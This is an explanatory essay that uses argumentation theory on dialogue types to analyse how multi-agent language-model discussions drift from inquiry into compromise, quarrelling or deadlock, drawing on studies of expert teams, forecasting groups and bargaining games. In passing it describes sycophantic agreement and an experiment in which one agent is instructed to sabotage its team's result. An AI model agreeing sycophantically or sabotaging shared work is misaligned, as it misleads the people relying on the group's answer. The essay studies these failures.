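# How discussions between language-model agents turn from joint inquiry into bargaining, quarrelling or deadlock

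## Kinds of dialogue and shifts between them

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Engineers turn one into an *agent* by giving it a role, instructions and the ability to send and receive messages. They often have several agents discuss a question and return one answer, hoping that the group will catch errors a single agent would miss. Sometimes the discussion helps, but in other cases the agents settle on a figure halfway between a good estimate and a bad one, attack one another, or run out of time without deciding anything.

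Argumentation theory, the study of how people reason with one another, has terms for how discussions turn into bargaining, quarrelling or deadlock. It divides conversations into kinds, each with its own goal, and a conversation can shift from one kind to another without anyone announcing it. Whether this happens to language-model agents is an open question. They may begin by inquiring and end by bargaining, or they may only be making mistakes that observers describe as bargaining.

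### How agents hold a discussion

Suppose a mislabelled test result shows that one of a city's two bridges can no longer carry its rated load, and the city asks a committee of three agents whether it is the north or the south bridge. An engineer writes the instructions, which give one agent a corrosion survey, another the traffic loads and the third an inspection log. The instructions also state the question and the form of the answer. Such instructions usually include a line about how to behave, such as a request to work together towards the correct answer. That line can matter a good deal because it is often the agents' only indication of what sort of conversation they are in.

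The discussion runs in rounds, and in each round every agent reads the others' messages and replies. In the procedure called multi-agent debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the other answers and revises its own over several rounds. A model typically carries nothing over from one reply to the next, so the program that runs the discussion has to paste the earlier messages into each agent's input. The engineer chooses which messages to include, and may show an agent the full transcript, only the last round, only the messages of two neighbours, or a summary, with or without the speakers' names.

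Some discussions stop after a fixed number of rounds, others as soon as all the answers match. If the answers still differ at the end, the program may take a majority vote or an average, or ask a separate model to choose. If the agents must agree unanimously but reach the round limit first, the discussion has stalled, which computer scientists call a liveness failure. The stopping rule also affects what the agents could trade. Unanimity gives every agent a veto, so each could seek concessions in return for its consent, whereas the last dissenter under a majority vote has very little to trade because the others can decide without it.

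The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, divides a dialogue into an opening stage, an argumentation stage and a closing stage. In the opening stage, the participants agree to take part in a particular type of dialogue with a collective goal. For language-model agents, instructions take the place of this agreement, and the agents have no say in them.

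### Six types of dialogue

Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six basic types of dialogue in their book *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). The table follows their scheme as reprinted in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007). The last column has been added and contains invented remarks from people concerned with the two bridges.

| Type | Starting situation | Shared goal | Participants' own aims | A typical move |
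|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | Persuade the other side | "You accept that the cracks have grown, so you should accept that the north bridge is weaker." |
| Negotiation | Conflict of interests, and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best out of it for oneself | "I will sign if you put off the closure until spring." |
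| Inquiry | General ignorance | Growth of knowledge, and agreement | Find a proof or destroy one | "We have established the thickness of the girder. At that thickness it cannot carry the load." |
| Deliberation | Need for action | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome | "Closing one lane would cut the load and keep the buses running." |
| Information-seeking | One person's ignorance | Spread knowledge and reveal positions | Gain, pass on, show or hide what one knows | "When did divers last look at the south pier?" |
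| Eristic dialogue | Conflict and antagonism | Reach a provisional accommodation in the relationship | Strike the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | "You have misread every survey you ever touched." |

The types are normative models of how each kind of conversation should go, and real conversations fit them loosely. Walton later added a seventh type, discovery dialogue, in which the hypothesis worth testing emerges only during the conversation.

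Participants in an inquiry try to establish what is true, while those in a deliberation try to decide what to do. Engineers tend to call any careful exchange between agents "deliberation", but in the strict sense the term covers planning a budget and not solving an equation. As Walton describes them, an inquiry starts from a statement and ends when the participants have proved it, disproved it, or shown that the evidence is insufficient to do either. A deliberation starts from a practical question, with no thesis for anyone to prove, and should end with the best proposal offered, even if it is only marginally better than the rest. According to Walton and Macagno, an inquiry succeeds only when all the participants reach the same conclusion, whereas in a deliberation someone with authority may decide without general agreement.

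The distinction between deliberation and inquiry matters because the same behaviour can be appropriate in one and a mistake in the other. If one planner wants to close a bridge for four weeks and another wants eight, they may sensibly agree on six. The committee with the mislabelled test can't compromise in this way, because the failing bridge is either the north one or the south one. People who deliberate should also state their preferences, since the plan has to serve those it affects, whereas in an inquiry a preference for the north bridge is not evidence about which bridge is failing.

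In the strictest form of inquiry, participants never retract a statement they have accepted, a property Walton calls cumulativeness. Multi-agent debate cannot be cumulative, because agents are meant to revise their answers. Walton also allows for looser inquiries, where participants cooperate but may retract statements because opinions conflict and the evidence is uncertain. Discussions between agents about a matter of fact are inquiries of this looser kind.

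Persuasion sits awkwardly close to inquiry in such discussions. Cogan, Parsons and McBurney (2005), in *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?*, restated several of the types as conditions under which a software agent should open a dialogue about some proposition *p*. Their agents were not language models; they carried explicit stores of beliefs and intentions, and an agent counted as believing *p* when it had an argument for *p* that it could defend against every known counter-argument. Suppose agent *x* is considering a conversation with agent *y*. An inquiry is in order if all of the following hold:

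- *x* believes neither *p* nor not-*p*;
- *x* believes that *y* is in the same position;
- *x* intends that the two of them come to agree about *p*, that is, that both believe it or both believe its negation;
- *x* believes that *y* intends this as well.

For persuasion, *x* must already believe *p*, must think that *y* does not, and must intend *y* to come round.

In multi-agent debate, each agent gives an answer before reading anyone else's. By the second round, this procedure has put agents that disagree in roughly the position of persuaders, and they no longer meet the first condition for an inquiry. Walton and Macagno consider it ordinary for someone who reaches a conclusion during an inquiry to then try to convince the others. So arguing hard for an answer does not mean that an agent has given up the search for the truth. If the definition of "shift" included such arguing, nearly every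 discussion would contain shifts, and the definition would be useless.

### Embedded dialogues and illicit shifts

Walton defines a dialectical shift as a move from one type of dialogue to another partway through an argument. Many shifts are harmless. In his standard example, taken from earlier work on software agents, two agents deliberate about how to hang a picture. They work out that they need a hammer and a nail, and then negotiate over who will fetch which. The negotiation is *embedded* in the deliberation, meaning that it takes place within the larger dialogue and helps it towards its goal. Walton contrasts this with a negotiation between a union and management that deteriorates into bitter attacks. The quarrel doesn't help the two sides reach a deal, and may prevent one by leading to a strike.

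Walton and Macagno consider a shift licit if the original goal survives, as it does in an embedding, or if both parties agree on a new goal. They also describe two ways a shift can go wrong. It may be merely unconstructive, like most shifts into a quarrel, which serve nobody's purpose, or it may be strategic, with one party changing the type of dialogue to get its own way. In their example, a union leader who is supposed to be arguing that a pay rise is justified warns of a strike instead, replacing an argument with a threat and turning persuasion into negotiation. The president of the board replies with a threat of his own, and from then on nobody discusses whether the rise is justified.

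Walton and Macagno also discuss a building contract that requires concrete foundations but does not fix their depth. The contractor suggests two feet, while the owner thinks five is closer to normal. The contractor replies that he gave way on steel girders for the roof, so the owner should give way on the foundations. A sensible owner refuses the trade and asks about building standards, neighbouring houses and the risk of earthquakes. Walton and Macagno use the case to show a licit shift, from negotiation to information-seeking, which gets the parties out of a deadlock. It also shows why bargaining cannot settle some questions that come up during a negotiation, since the depth of foundation a house needs does not depend on concessions about the roof.

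According to *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993), what a commitment means depends on the type of dialogue. In a persuasion dialogue or an inquiry, committing oneself to a statement means standing behind its truth, whereas in a negotiation a commitment is a concession made in the hope of getting a comparable one from the other side. The paper also describes a "cascading effect", in which one shift between types of dialogue follows another, and illustrates it with a diagram linking critical discussion (a form of persuasion dialogue), negotiation and quarrel.

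The bridge committee can go through such a cascade. In the first round, the agent with the corrosion survey names the north bridge, the agent with the traffic loads names the south, and the agent with the inspection log has no view. In the second round, the log agent asks how old the survey is, and the other two divide up the tables that need rechecking. The question is information-seeking and the division of labour is a small negotiation, but both serve the inquiry. In the third round, the load agent turns to persuasion, arguing from figures that the corrosion agent has already accepted, and this still serves the inquiry.

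The change comes in the fourth round, when the corrosion agent offers to stop disputing the traffic figures if the load agent will let the report name the north bridge first. The load agent agrees, provided that the report also calls the south bridge partly unsafe. Neither message mentions steel or lorries. The traffic figures are no more accurate than before, and the draft now includes some criticism of each bridge that no measurement supports.

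In the fifth round, the log agent objects that the draft cannot be right. The corrosion agent replies that the log agent has sided with the load agent from the start and cannot read a survey. The load agent joins in. By the sixth round, the messages no longer mention the bridges, and the discussion reaches the round limit without an answer.

The inquiry failed in round four, before the quarrel that an observer would notice. If the log agent had kept quiet, the committee would have returned a polite, unanimous and false report. Someone who read only that report could not have told whether the agents had bargained or misread the survey. The trade in round four might have been proper if the city had asked how to divide one repair budget between two bridges.

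### What counts as a shift

For the purpose of explaining failures, a discussion has shifted when its participants make a sustained run of moves that serve the goal of another type of dialogue without having agreed to switch to it.

Moves from another type of dialogue have to be sustained to count as a shift, because ordinary discussions mix types. Walton and Macagno list the committee meeting as a mixed dialogue that is mainly deliberation but in which every other type can occur. One sharp remark or one offer to meet halfway is normal in a meeting.

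The moves must also serve the other goal, not just sound as if they do. An agent may write "I propose a compromise" and then give an excellent argument. A better sign of bargaining is that one agent accepts a claim on the condition that another accepts a different claim, when neither claim supports the other. For such cases, Walton and Macagno compare a reply with the replies that the previous move left open. In their example, a wife offers to cook if her husband washes the dishes, and he answers, "Why should I?" Her offer left room for a refusal or a counter-offer, but he treats it as a thesis for her to defend, and Walton and Macagno conclude that he is trying to make her lose.

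Agents seldom discuss what kind of conversation they are having, so evidence of what they agreed to has to come mostly from their instructions. If an engineer tells two agents that they represent a buyer and a seller, their bargaining is not a shift. If the instructions allow only one debater to win, the engineer has asked for something close to an eristic dialogue, and boasting is a predictable result. The term "shift" fits best when the engineer tells the agents to seek the truth and they do something else.

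The boundaries between types of dialogue are unclear even when the types are defined. *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014) reports a questionnaire in which 286 American undergraduates rated statements about what they try to do in arguments, such as "I try to find the truth" for inquiry and "I try to make a deal with the other person" for negotiation. Students who scored high on seeking and giving information also tended to score high on negotiation, deliberation and inquiry. Eristic, or quarrelsome, scores were essentially unrelated to the others, except to deliberation. The questionnaire measured how students see themselves, which may differ from how they argue, and it did not cover software. Still, the results give some reason to expect that readers of a transcript will recognise a quarrel more reliably than they will tell inquiry from negotiation. Coding schemes and formal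 dialogue protocols are meant to reduce this difficulty.

An inquiry that reaches a false conclusion because of a faulty survey or an arithmetic error has not shifted to another kind of dialogue. An answer midway between two estimates can also come from inquiry. If two equally reliable gauges put the thickness of a girder at 6 and 10 millimetres, reporting 8 is a reasonable way to pool the measurements, and no one has conceded anything. But two stubborn agents could also arrive at 8 by each giving up 2 millimetres to end the discussion. Only the messages, or an experiment that varies the agents' reasons for conceding, can distinguish the two cases.

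A stall isn't good evidence of bargaining or quarrelling either. Walton's inquiry may properly end with the finding that the evidence settles nothing, but a program that requires the name of one bridge can't accept that finding as an answer, so careful agents may keep exchanging arguments until they reach the limit. Agents may also stall because they misread the stopping rule or repeat themselves. All of this is obstruction in the sense that it keeps the group from deciding.

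In hasty agreement, or premature consensus, the agents stop before anybody has checked the answer. They are still pursuing the goal of the inquiry, but badly. One common cause may be sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a view because others hold it rather than because there is reason to think it right. A sycophantic agent concedes without asking for anything in return, so its behaviour looks more like surrender than bargaining.

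### Can agents without interests bargain?

Walton describes negotiation as rooted in interests and not in the pursuit of truth. This raises a difficulty for language-model agents that does not arise for human committees. A contractor saves money on shallow foundations, but it is hard to see what the corrosion agent gains if the report names the north bridge first, since it has no money or reputation at stake. Often the agents are copies of a single model and differ only in their instructions and some randomness in how each produces text. If bargaining requires a conflict of interests, most of these agents seem unable to bargain at all. Their offers and concessions would then only resemble bargaining, perhaps because the models learned from human writing that contains a great deal of it.

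In his 1993 paper, however, Walton treats a participant's commitments as what one can infer from what the participant says and does in the dialogue, not as a state of mind. On that view, an agent can make a concession without wanting anything, just as it can assert a statement without believing it. If each agent's acceptance of a claim depends on what the others accept in return, the group's answer will reflect the trade rather than the evidence, whatever is happening inside the model.

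But this argument covers only commitments. Walton and Krabbe's types also include the participants' own aims, and the older work on software agents offers little help with those. Cogan and colleagues could say what their agents intended because the agents' design included a store of intentions. A language model has no such store, so an observer has to infer its aims from its instructions and conduct, and can easily read an aim into a turn of phrase.

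Bargaining may also be possible without private gain. The members of a prize jury may all want only the best book to win, and still trade first prize for second when they cannot convince one another. It is enough that each holds to a position and that all prefer a deal to a deadlock. Agents instructed to return one answer within six rounds arguably have that preference. In the terms of the table, they need to cooperate but have no conflict of interests. Whether they also give up their positions only in return for a concession depends on the model and the instructions, and can be tested.

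An experimenter can test whether agents are bargaining by giving them the same question twice, once with instructions that make one answer more favourable to one of them and once without. If an agent concedes less readily when it has something to lose, its interests are affecting the discussion and "bargaining" is a fair description. If the agents concede just as readily and in the same places either way, it is simpler to say that they tend to move towards whatever the others have written. An engineer who accepts the first explanation will look for the conflicting instructions and remove them, while one who accepts the second must change how the agents respond to disagreement.

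## Teams that split the difference with their expert

Agents with opposed interests can be expected to bargain, so a better test of whether inquiry turns into bargaining is a team whose members are all told to find the right answer, and one of whom knows more than the rest. Once the others know who the expert is, they should have nothing to negotiate. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied such teams of language models in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Most of the teams did worse than the expert would have done alone, and the other members often proposed something between the expert's view and their own, which the researchers call *integrative compromise*.

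The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but that figure comes from teams that did not know who the expert was. The word "compromise" may also suggest more negotiation than took place.

### One informed member in a team of four

Each team's four agents first answered alone, then shared their answers, then discussed the task for exactly four rounds. They spoke in a new random order each round and read everything written so far. Each agent then gave a final answer separately, and the majority answer became the team's, so no agent had a veto.

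Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In Moon Survival, the team has crash-landed on the Moon and ranks 15 items by how useful they are. Lost at Sea is the same exercise after a fire on a yacht. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates. The facts that everyone holds point to the wrong order, and the decisive facts are private at first. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile. Pappu and colleagues made one agent the expert by giving it all the relevant information, either the reasoning behind the official survival rankings or all the private facts about the candidates. For these tasks they used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024. Each team had four agents, either all the same model or two of each.

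A ranking's score is the sum of the distances between each item's place on the team's list and its official place. A perfect list scores 0, and a random ordering of 15 items scores about 75 on average.

In one condition, the team did not know which agent was the expert. In another, the researchers named the expert before the discussion and told everyone to adopt its complete ranking as a baseline, changing a place only for a clear reason. The instructions included "Avoid compromising or averaging". The researchers compared both kinds of team with the expert working alone. The *identification gap* is the difference between the two kinds of team, which is what a team loses by not knowing whom to follow. The *leveraging gap* is the difference between the team with a named expert and the expert alone, which is what a team loses even when it knows whom to follow.

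To compare tasks with different scales, they divide by the expert's result:

relative synergy gap = (team's error − expert's error) / expert's error

If the score is accuracy, the gap is the expert's accuracy minus the team's, divided by the expert's. A gap of 0% means the team matched its expert, and a gap of 100% on a ranking task means the team's error was twice the expert's.

| Average ranking error | Expert alone | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
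|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon Survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made no difference in Moon Survival and very little in Lost at Sea. With the expert named, the published relative gaps are 81.8% for Moon Survival, 58.6% for Lost at Sea and 73.5% for the student election. The student election figure is less reliable, because the absolute gap printed for that task is smaller than the difference between the two printed errors. So the teams' trouble on the survival tasks did not come from failing to identify the expert.

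The last column of the table is a control in which all four agents had the expert's information. These teams did about as well as a single expert, so four rounds of discussion do not spoil a ranking that the agents already more or less share. Any loss in performance therefore has to do with disagreement between informed and uninformed agents.

The researchers also ran teams in which they divided the information among the members. They compared these teams with an agent that held all the information and was not on the team. In the student election, telling the teams who knew about which candidate cut the gap from 66.0% to 17.3%, with a standard error of 17.7 points. The remaining gap is indistinguishable from zero, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that teams fail on every task whether or not they know their experts.

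### Where the 41.1% comes from

Pappu and colleagues also ran stronger teams on 100 problems from each of five standard tests: the multiple-choice tests MMLU Pro and GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA (short factual questions), MATH-500, and the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from specialists. The team for that last test consisted of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No agent received extra information this time. The "expert" on a problem was an agent that had answered it correctly, picked at random if several had. If none had, the expert was the model with the best overall score.

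| Accuracy, % | Best single model | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | At least one agent correct | Published gap | Gap with expert named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 | 14.4 | 6.5 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 | 41.1 | 24.2 |
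| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 20.3 | 5.1 |

The final column is calculated from the others. The published gap for Humanity's Last Exam is (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5, or 41.1%. The 28.0 is the score of teams that had not learned who the expert was; the gap for teams that had is 24.2%. The 47.5 is the percentage of problems that at least one of the four agents got right, so the gap compares teams with an ideal chooser who picks a correct agent whenever there is one. Some of those agents will have been right by luck. An agent that guesses blindly on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, and would then count as the expert on that question.

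When told which agent was the expert, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests and came within half a point of it on the fifth. This comparison favors the teams, because the researchers needed the correct answers to know which agent to name, and a model working alone had no such help. For SimpleQA, the instructions even described the expert's first answer as known to be correct. A team that always copied the named agent would have reached the ideal score, so the teams' shortfall of 2.3 to 11.5 points reflects a failure to follow good advice.

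The column where the expert is unnamed is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use a team at all. In that column, the teams scored below the best single model on every test, though on four of them the gap was two points or less, and a point is one problem out of 100. The gap was larger on MATH-500, where GPT-4o-mini scored 73.5% alone and 63.0% with three weaker models.

Splitting the difference can't explain all these losses, because a multiple-choice question has no midpoint between options B and C. On Humanity's Last Exam, discussion also moved the team most of the way towards the score of its strongest member, GPT-5, although nobody had told the team which member that was. The four models averaged 17.6% alone, and a majority vote without discussion gave 14.0%, but the team that talked reached 28.0%, one point below GPT-5. Pappu and colleagues looked for compromises only in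 the transcripts of the three ranking tasks, so their findings on compromise cover only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini and may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### A heater on the Moon

In the published example from Moon Survival, a team that has been told which agent is the expert discusses where to rank a heating unit. One non-expert thinks 7th place is reasonable, just below the first-aid kit. The expert refuses to move the unit up because the crew will be on the light side of the Moon and the spacesuits regulate their own temperature. Another non-expert says the expert has valid points, refers to the arguments on both sides, and proposes 8th place as a compromise.

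NASA's key ranks the heating unit 13th of 15 because it is "Not needed unless on dark side", the same reason the expert gave. If a team started from the official list and moved the heater from 13th to 8th, the heater would be five places out. The parachute silk, life raft, signal flares, pistols and powdered milk, originally 8th to 12th, would each move down one place, adding five more and raising the total error from 0 to 10.

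In Moon Survival, teams with a named expert did 10.6 points worse on average than that expert, so one concession of this size could account for nearly all of the loss. The effect would be different on a real list, because the expert's own ranking was already about 15 points off and moving an item can correct a mistake as well as add one.

The printed exchange doesn't include the expert's ranking for the heater. If the expert followed the official key and ranked it 13th, the midpoint between that and the non-experts' 7th would be 10th. The "compromise" of 8th would then be five places from the expert's ranking and only one from the non-experts'.

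### Counting compromises

To see whether such moves are associated with bad results, Pappu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label the turns in about 30 conversations per task, all with the expert named. It labelled a non-expert's turn *epistemic deference* if the agent gave way because of the expert's standing, or *integrative compromise* if the agent proposed a middle ranking. It labelled an expert's turn *strategic persistence* if the expert held its position, or *epistemic flexibility* if the expert changed its advice to suit the others. It did not label turns without an explicit disagreement.

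Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with Gemini 94% of the time. This is reassuring, but somewhat less than it sounds, because raw agreement doesn't correct for matches by chance and each labelled turn was a choice between only two options. The rules prevented Gemini from giving an expert's label to a non-expert or the reverse.

The researchers then correlated the number of moves of each kind with the gap between team and expert. A positive correlation means that teams that made more of these moves did worse.

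| Correlation with the gap | Moon Survival | Lost at Sea | Student Body President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert defers | −0.44 | −0.06 | −0.68 |
| Non-expert proposes a compromise | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Expert persists | −0.27 | 0.20 | −0.57 |
| Expert gives way | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.61 |

In Moon Survival and the student election, teams whose members compromised more did clearly worse, and teams whose members deferred more did better. None of the correlations for Lost at Sea is statistically significant. Three have the same sign as in the other tasks, but the expert's persistence went with slightly worse results rather than better ones. Pappu and colleagues nevertheless describe the Lost at Sea correlations as having the same direction as the others.

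None of this shows that compromise caused the errors. Teams whose non-experts started with rankings far from the expert's had more to compromise about, and would probably have ended with a worse list anyway. The conversations also come from three mixtures of models. If one model both compromises more and ranks worse, pooling the mixtures will produce a correlation between compromise and error even if compromising does no harm.

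Better evidence comes from changing the teams' instructions. The researchers ran an automated search for wording that would improve the teams' scores. For Moon Survival, it produced instructions to copy the expert exactly unless there was an overwhelming case against it, and never to move an item to a middle place just because the agents disagreed. The average error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, which closed two thirds of the gap between the teams and the expert alone, whose error was 13.6. So getting agents to defer does help, and wording matters more than the paper's conclusion that the bottleneck is "team deliberation itself, not prompt phrasing" would suggest. But instructions this strict suppress all departures from the expert's list, including those caused by muddled arguments and plain slips, so one can't tell how much of the improvement came from ending compromises.

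### Bargaining, or pooling opinions?

Suppose compromise does cause some of the loss. Should one call it bargaining?

One reason to see this as bargaining is that neither side convinces the other, and both give ground so that the group can finish. In a strict compromise, each party still prefers its original position, and they can reach a deal without answering each other's arguments. That would explain why the proposal to put the heater 8th leaves out whether the crew is on the light side, which ought to settle the matter. Both experts and non-experts made concessions, and concessions from either were associated with bad results.

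But these exchanges look like negotiation partly because of how they were labelled. Pappu and colleagues took their code for compromise from a theory of how people negotiate, and their scheme does not record whether a concession was conditional. In the heating-unit exchange, the second non-expert accepts the expert's placing of the rope without asking for a change to the heater's placing in return. It did not need a deal, because three non-experts can outvote one expert. The scheme also has no label for a non-expert that adopts the expert's placing because the expert gave a good reason. An inquiry would consist largely of such moves, but under this scheme they either go unrecorded or count as deference.

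The other reading is that the agents pool their opinions, which is sensible among equals, as with the two gauges on the girder. When the team includes an expert, how sensible pooling is depends on how much better the expert is. Suppose the expert's estimates of some number are typically off by 1 and those of three non-experts by *k*, and that all four err independently and without bias in either direction. A plain average then has an error variance of (1 + 3*k*²) / 16, which is lower than the expert's own variance of 1 as long as *k* is below about 2.2. A team with three members who are twice as inaccurate as the expert can therefore still do better by averaging than by listening to the expert alone.

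However, agents that are copies of one model are unlikely to err independently. If the three non-experts all make the same mistake, their agreement adds little evidence. The variance becomes (1 + 9*k*²) / 16, and averaging is more accurate than relying on the expert alone only when *k* is below about 1.3.

Someone who knew all this and pooled the answers carefully would give the expert more weight than the others. With independent errors and *k* = 3, the best weights are 75% for the expert and about 8% for each of the others. The weighting therefore looks wrong in the heater example. The proposal is one place away from the non-expert's suggestion and five from the official answer, as if nobody had named an expert.

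The scoring makes a middle position even worse. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the heater belongs 13th and a 20% chance that it belongs 7th. Placing it 13th means missing by 1.2 places on average, while placing it 8th means missing by 4.2. Under this scoring, a place in between is never better than the likelier end, so a pooler who thought the expert was probably right should have left the heater where the expert wanted it. The agents may not have known how they would be scored, though, so perhaps their hedging is excusable.

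On the published evidence, pooling with poor weights seems a better description than bargaining. Pooling requires neither interests nor conditional offers, and the printed excerpts contain no such offers. The philosophers whose work lies behind the deference label would still object to pooling, because they think a layperson who recognises a genuine expert should replace their own judgement with the expert's, not merely add the expert's to it. That may be too much to ask here, because Pappu and colleagues told the agents which of the four rankings was the most accurate but not by how much, so the agents couldn't work out how far to defer.

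One could test this by telling the agents that the expert's past errors were half as large as theirs, or a tenth as large, and seeing whether their compromise changes. Agents that pool their estimates should end up closer to the expert when they are told it is more reliable. If they propose the same halfway point whatever the figures, they are splitting the difference out of habit. One could also check the final answers that each agent already gave separately, which would need no new discussions. An agent that gave up a place in the ranking only to reach agreement might go back to its own ranking there, whereas one that had changed its estimate would have no reason to.

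It is also unclear why these agents gave the expert so little weight, since models elsewhere defer rather easily. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that labels such as "expert" or "team lead" make models more likely to choose the endorsed answer, whether it is right or wrong. In *Belief in Authority* (2026), agents in authoritative roles kept their positions while agents playing the general public moved towards those positions. One possible explanation is that the expert here was another model, since models in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) gave more weight to human experts than to other language models. Another is that adopting a whole list of 15 items while following several lines of instructions is harder for a small model than choosing between two answers. Pappu and colleagues hypothesise that training models to be agreeable encourages compromise, but they did not compare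 trained models with versions that lack this training.

### Larger teams and saboteurs

Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight on the three ranking tasks. On all three, larger teams fell further behind their expert, even when the expert was named. The correlation between team size and this gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. Pappu and colleagues suggest that more members mean more pressure to accommodate everyone, or that larger discussions are harder to coordinate.

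Equal weighting would produce the same pattern without any pressure. If every member counts the same and the non-experts roughly agree, the average lies halfway from the expert's view to theirs in a team of two, three quarters of the way in a team of four, and seven eighths in a team of eight. The expert also loses influence in the final vote, where its share falls from a half to an eighth. The published correlations can't separate the effect of the discussion from that of the vote.

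The researchers suggest that splitting the difference may also protect a team from sabotage, because it dilutes a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's. In a further experiment, they gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse. No other agent had special information. The damage was small in both survival tasks.

A simple case shows how that could work. Three honest agents put an item in place *r*, and the saboteur, who reverses their list, puts it in place 16 − *r*. The average is (3*r* + 16 − *r*) / 4, or *r*/2 + 4. This rises with *r*, so sorting the items by average place reproduces the honest agents' list. An expert who disagrees with three like-minded colleagues is in much the same position as the saboteur.

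Other explanations fit equally well. Even a weak model can tell that oxygen does not belong at the bottom of the list, and may have ignored the saboteur. The vote alone would also have protected the team. Teams of two would help to decide between these explanations, because averaging a pair's rankings puts every item in place 8 and so gives no protection. But with only three runs per condition, the experiment is too small to settle the question.

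### A forecast of 0.35

A group without an expert can also end up at a strange midpoint. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) organised one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in five ways and had each arrangement forecast 100 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on what will happen. In the consensus arrangement, three agents revised their forecasts until the probabilities were within 0.05 of one another or three rounds had passed.

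One question was whether the actress Renate Reinsve would receive a Best Actress nomination. The market probability was 0.87, and the other four arrangements gave forecasts between 0.83 and 0.87. The consensus group settled on 0.35, and she was nominated. Forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. The consensus group scored 0.42, while none of the others scored above 0.03.

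Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this *midpoint anchoring* and report that the agents converged on 0.35 from diverse starting positions, but they do not list those positions. A midpoint of 0.35 is a little odd, because if one of the three agents began near 0.85, as the other arrangements suggest, the remaining two must have averaged 0.10. That is possible, but one low forecast may instead have pulled the others down, in which case the agents were following rather than meeting halfway. On a question about the price of crude oil, where the event did happen, the consensus group ended at 0.15, which does not look like a midpoint, since the arrangements without rounds of mutual revision gave 0.55 to 0.85. Neither question is typical, as both are among the three on which the five arrangements disagreed most.

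Over all the questions, the consensus group had the worst average penalty, 0.181. Three agents that forecast separately, with a program pooling their numbers, scored 0.159 at about the same cost. The difference could be due to chance, since its p-value is 0.082 and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov would have required 0.005 with ten pairs of arrangements to compare. They estimate that about 500 questions would settle it. If the difference holds up, it will be hard to attribute to the midpoint itself, because a pooled forecast is also a kind of midpoint. The harm would have to come from how the agents change one another's estimates before they agree on a number.

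## Bargaining between agents whose interests conflict

Nobody asked the teams with an expert to bargain, so it is hard to say whether they did. We can compare them with agents instructed to negotiate, but the comparison is awkward because language models negotiate oddly. The models concede a lot, often get nothing in return, and sometimes reveal the one number they should keep secret.

A party's *reservation value* is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. If a seller will take no less than $225,000 for a house and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000, both gain from any price in between. Both want a deal, and they disagree only about where in that range the price should fall.

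### Generous offers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents in a trading game. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, nine offers in all, and cannot send messages. Each player earns the increase in its chips' total value. For example, a player who values blue chips at $0.30 gains $0.10 by trading three of them for two green ones.

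The researchers ran the game with 216 people, then replayed the same starting positions with May 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and with the statistical agents. Each statistical agent tracked which values the other players might hold, made the offer with the highest expected gain, and ruled out any values that the replies contradicted. Each kind of player played only with its own kind.

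With three colours, GPT-4o achieved 62% of the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off, and people achieved 59%. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, while the models often offered more chips than they requested, up to five for one. More of the models' offers than people's would have lost the proposer money. Other copies of the same model usually accepted the models' offers. The statistical agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, but still earned the most, 74% to 80% of the possible gain depending on the number of colours.

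Qian and colleagues call the models' proposals concessionary and acceptance-seeking, and suggest that training on cooperative dialogue may be one cause. But a model can also make an offer that loses money because it multiplied incorrectly, and a record of chips doesn't show whether it was being generous or miscalculated. Two later models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not reliably propose valid trades, so keeping track of the chips and their values was evidently hard.

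Models that are openly bargaining can concede quickly, so quick concessions in a discussion about facts do not show that the agents are not bargaining. Concessions are a poor sign either way, since an honest inquirer concedes whenever the evidence goes against it. Offers are a somewhat better sign of bargaining, because an inquiry needs few of them apart from arrangements about who will check what.

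### Concessions without a return

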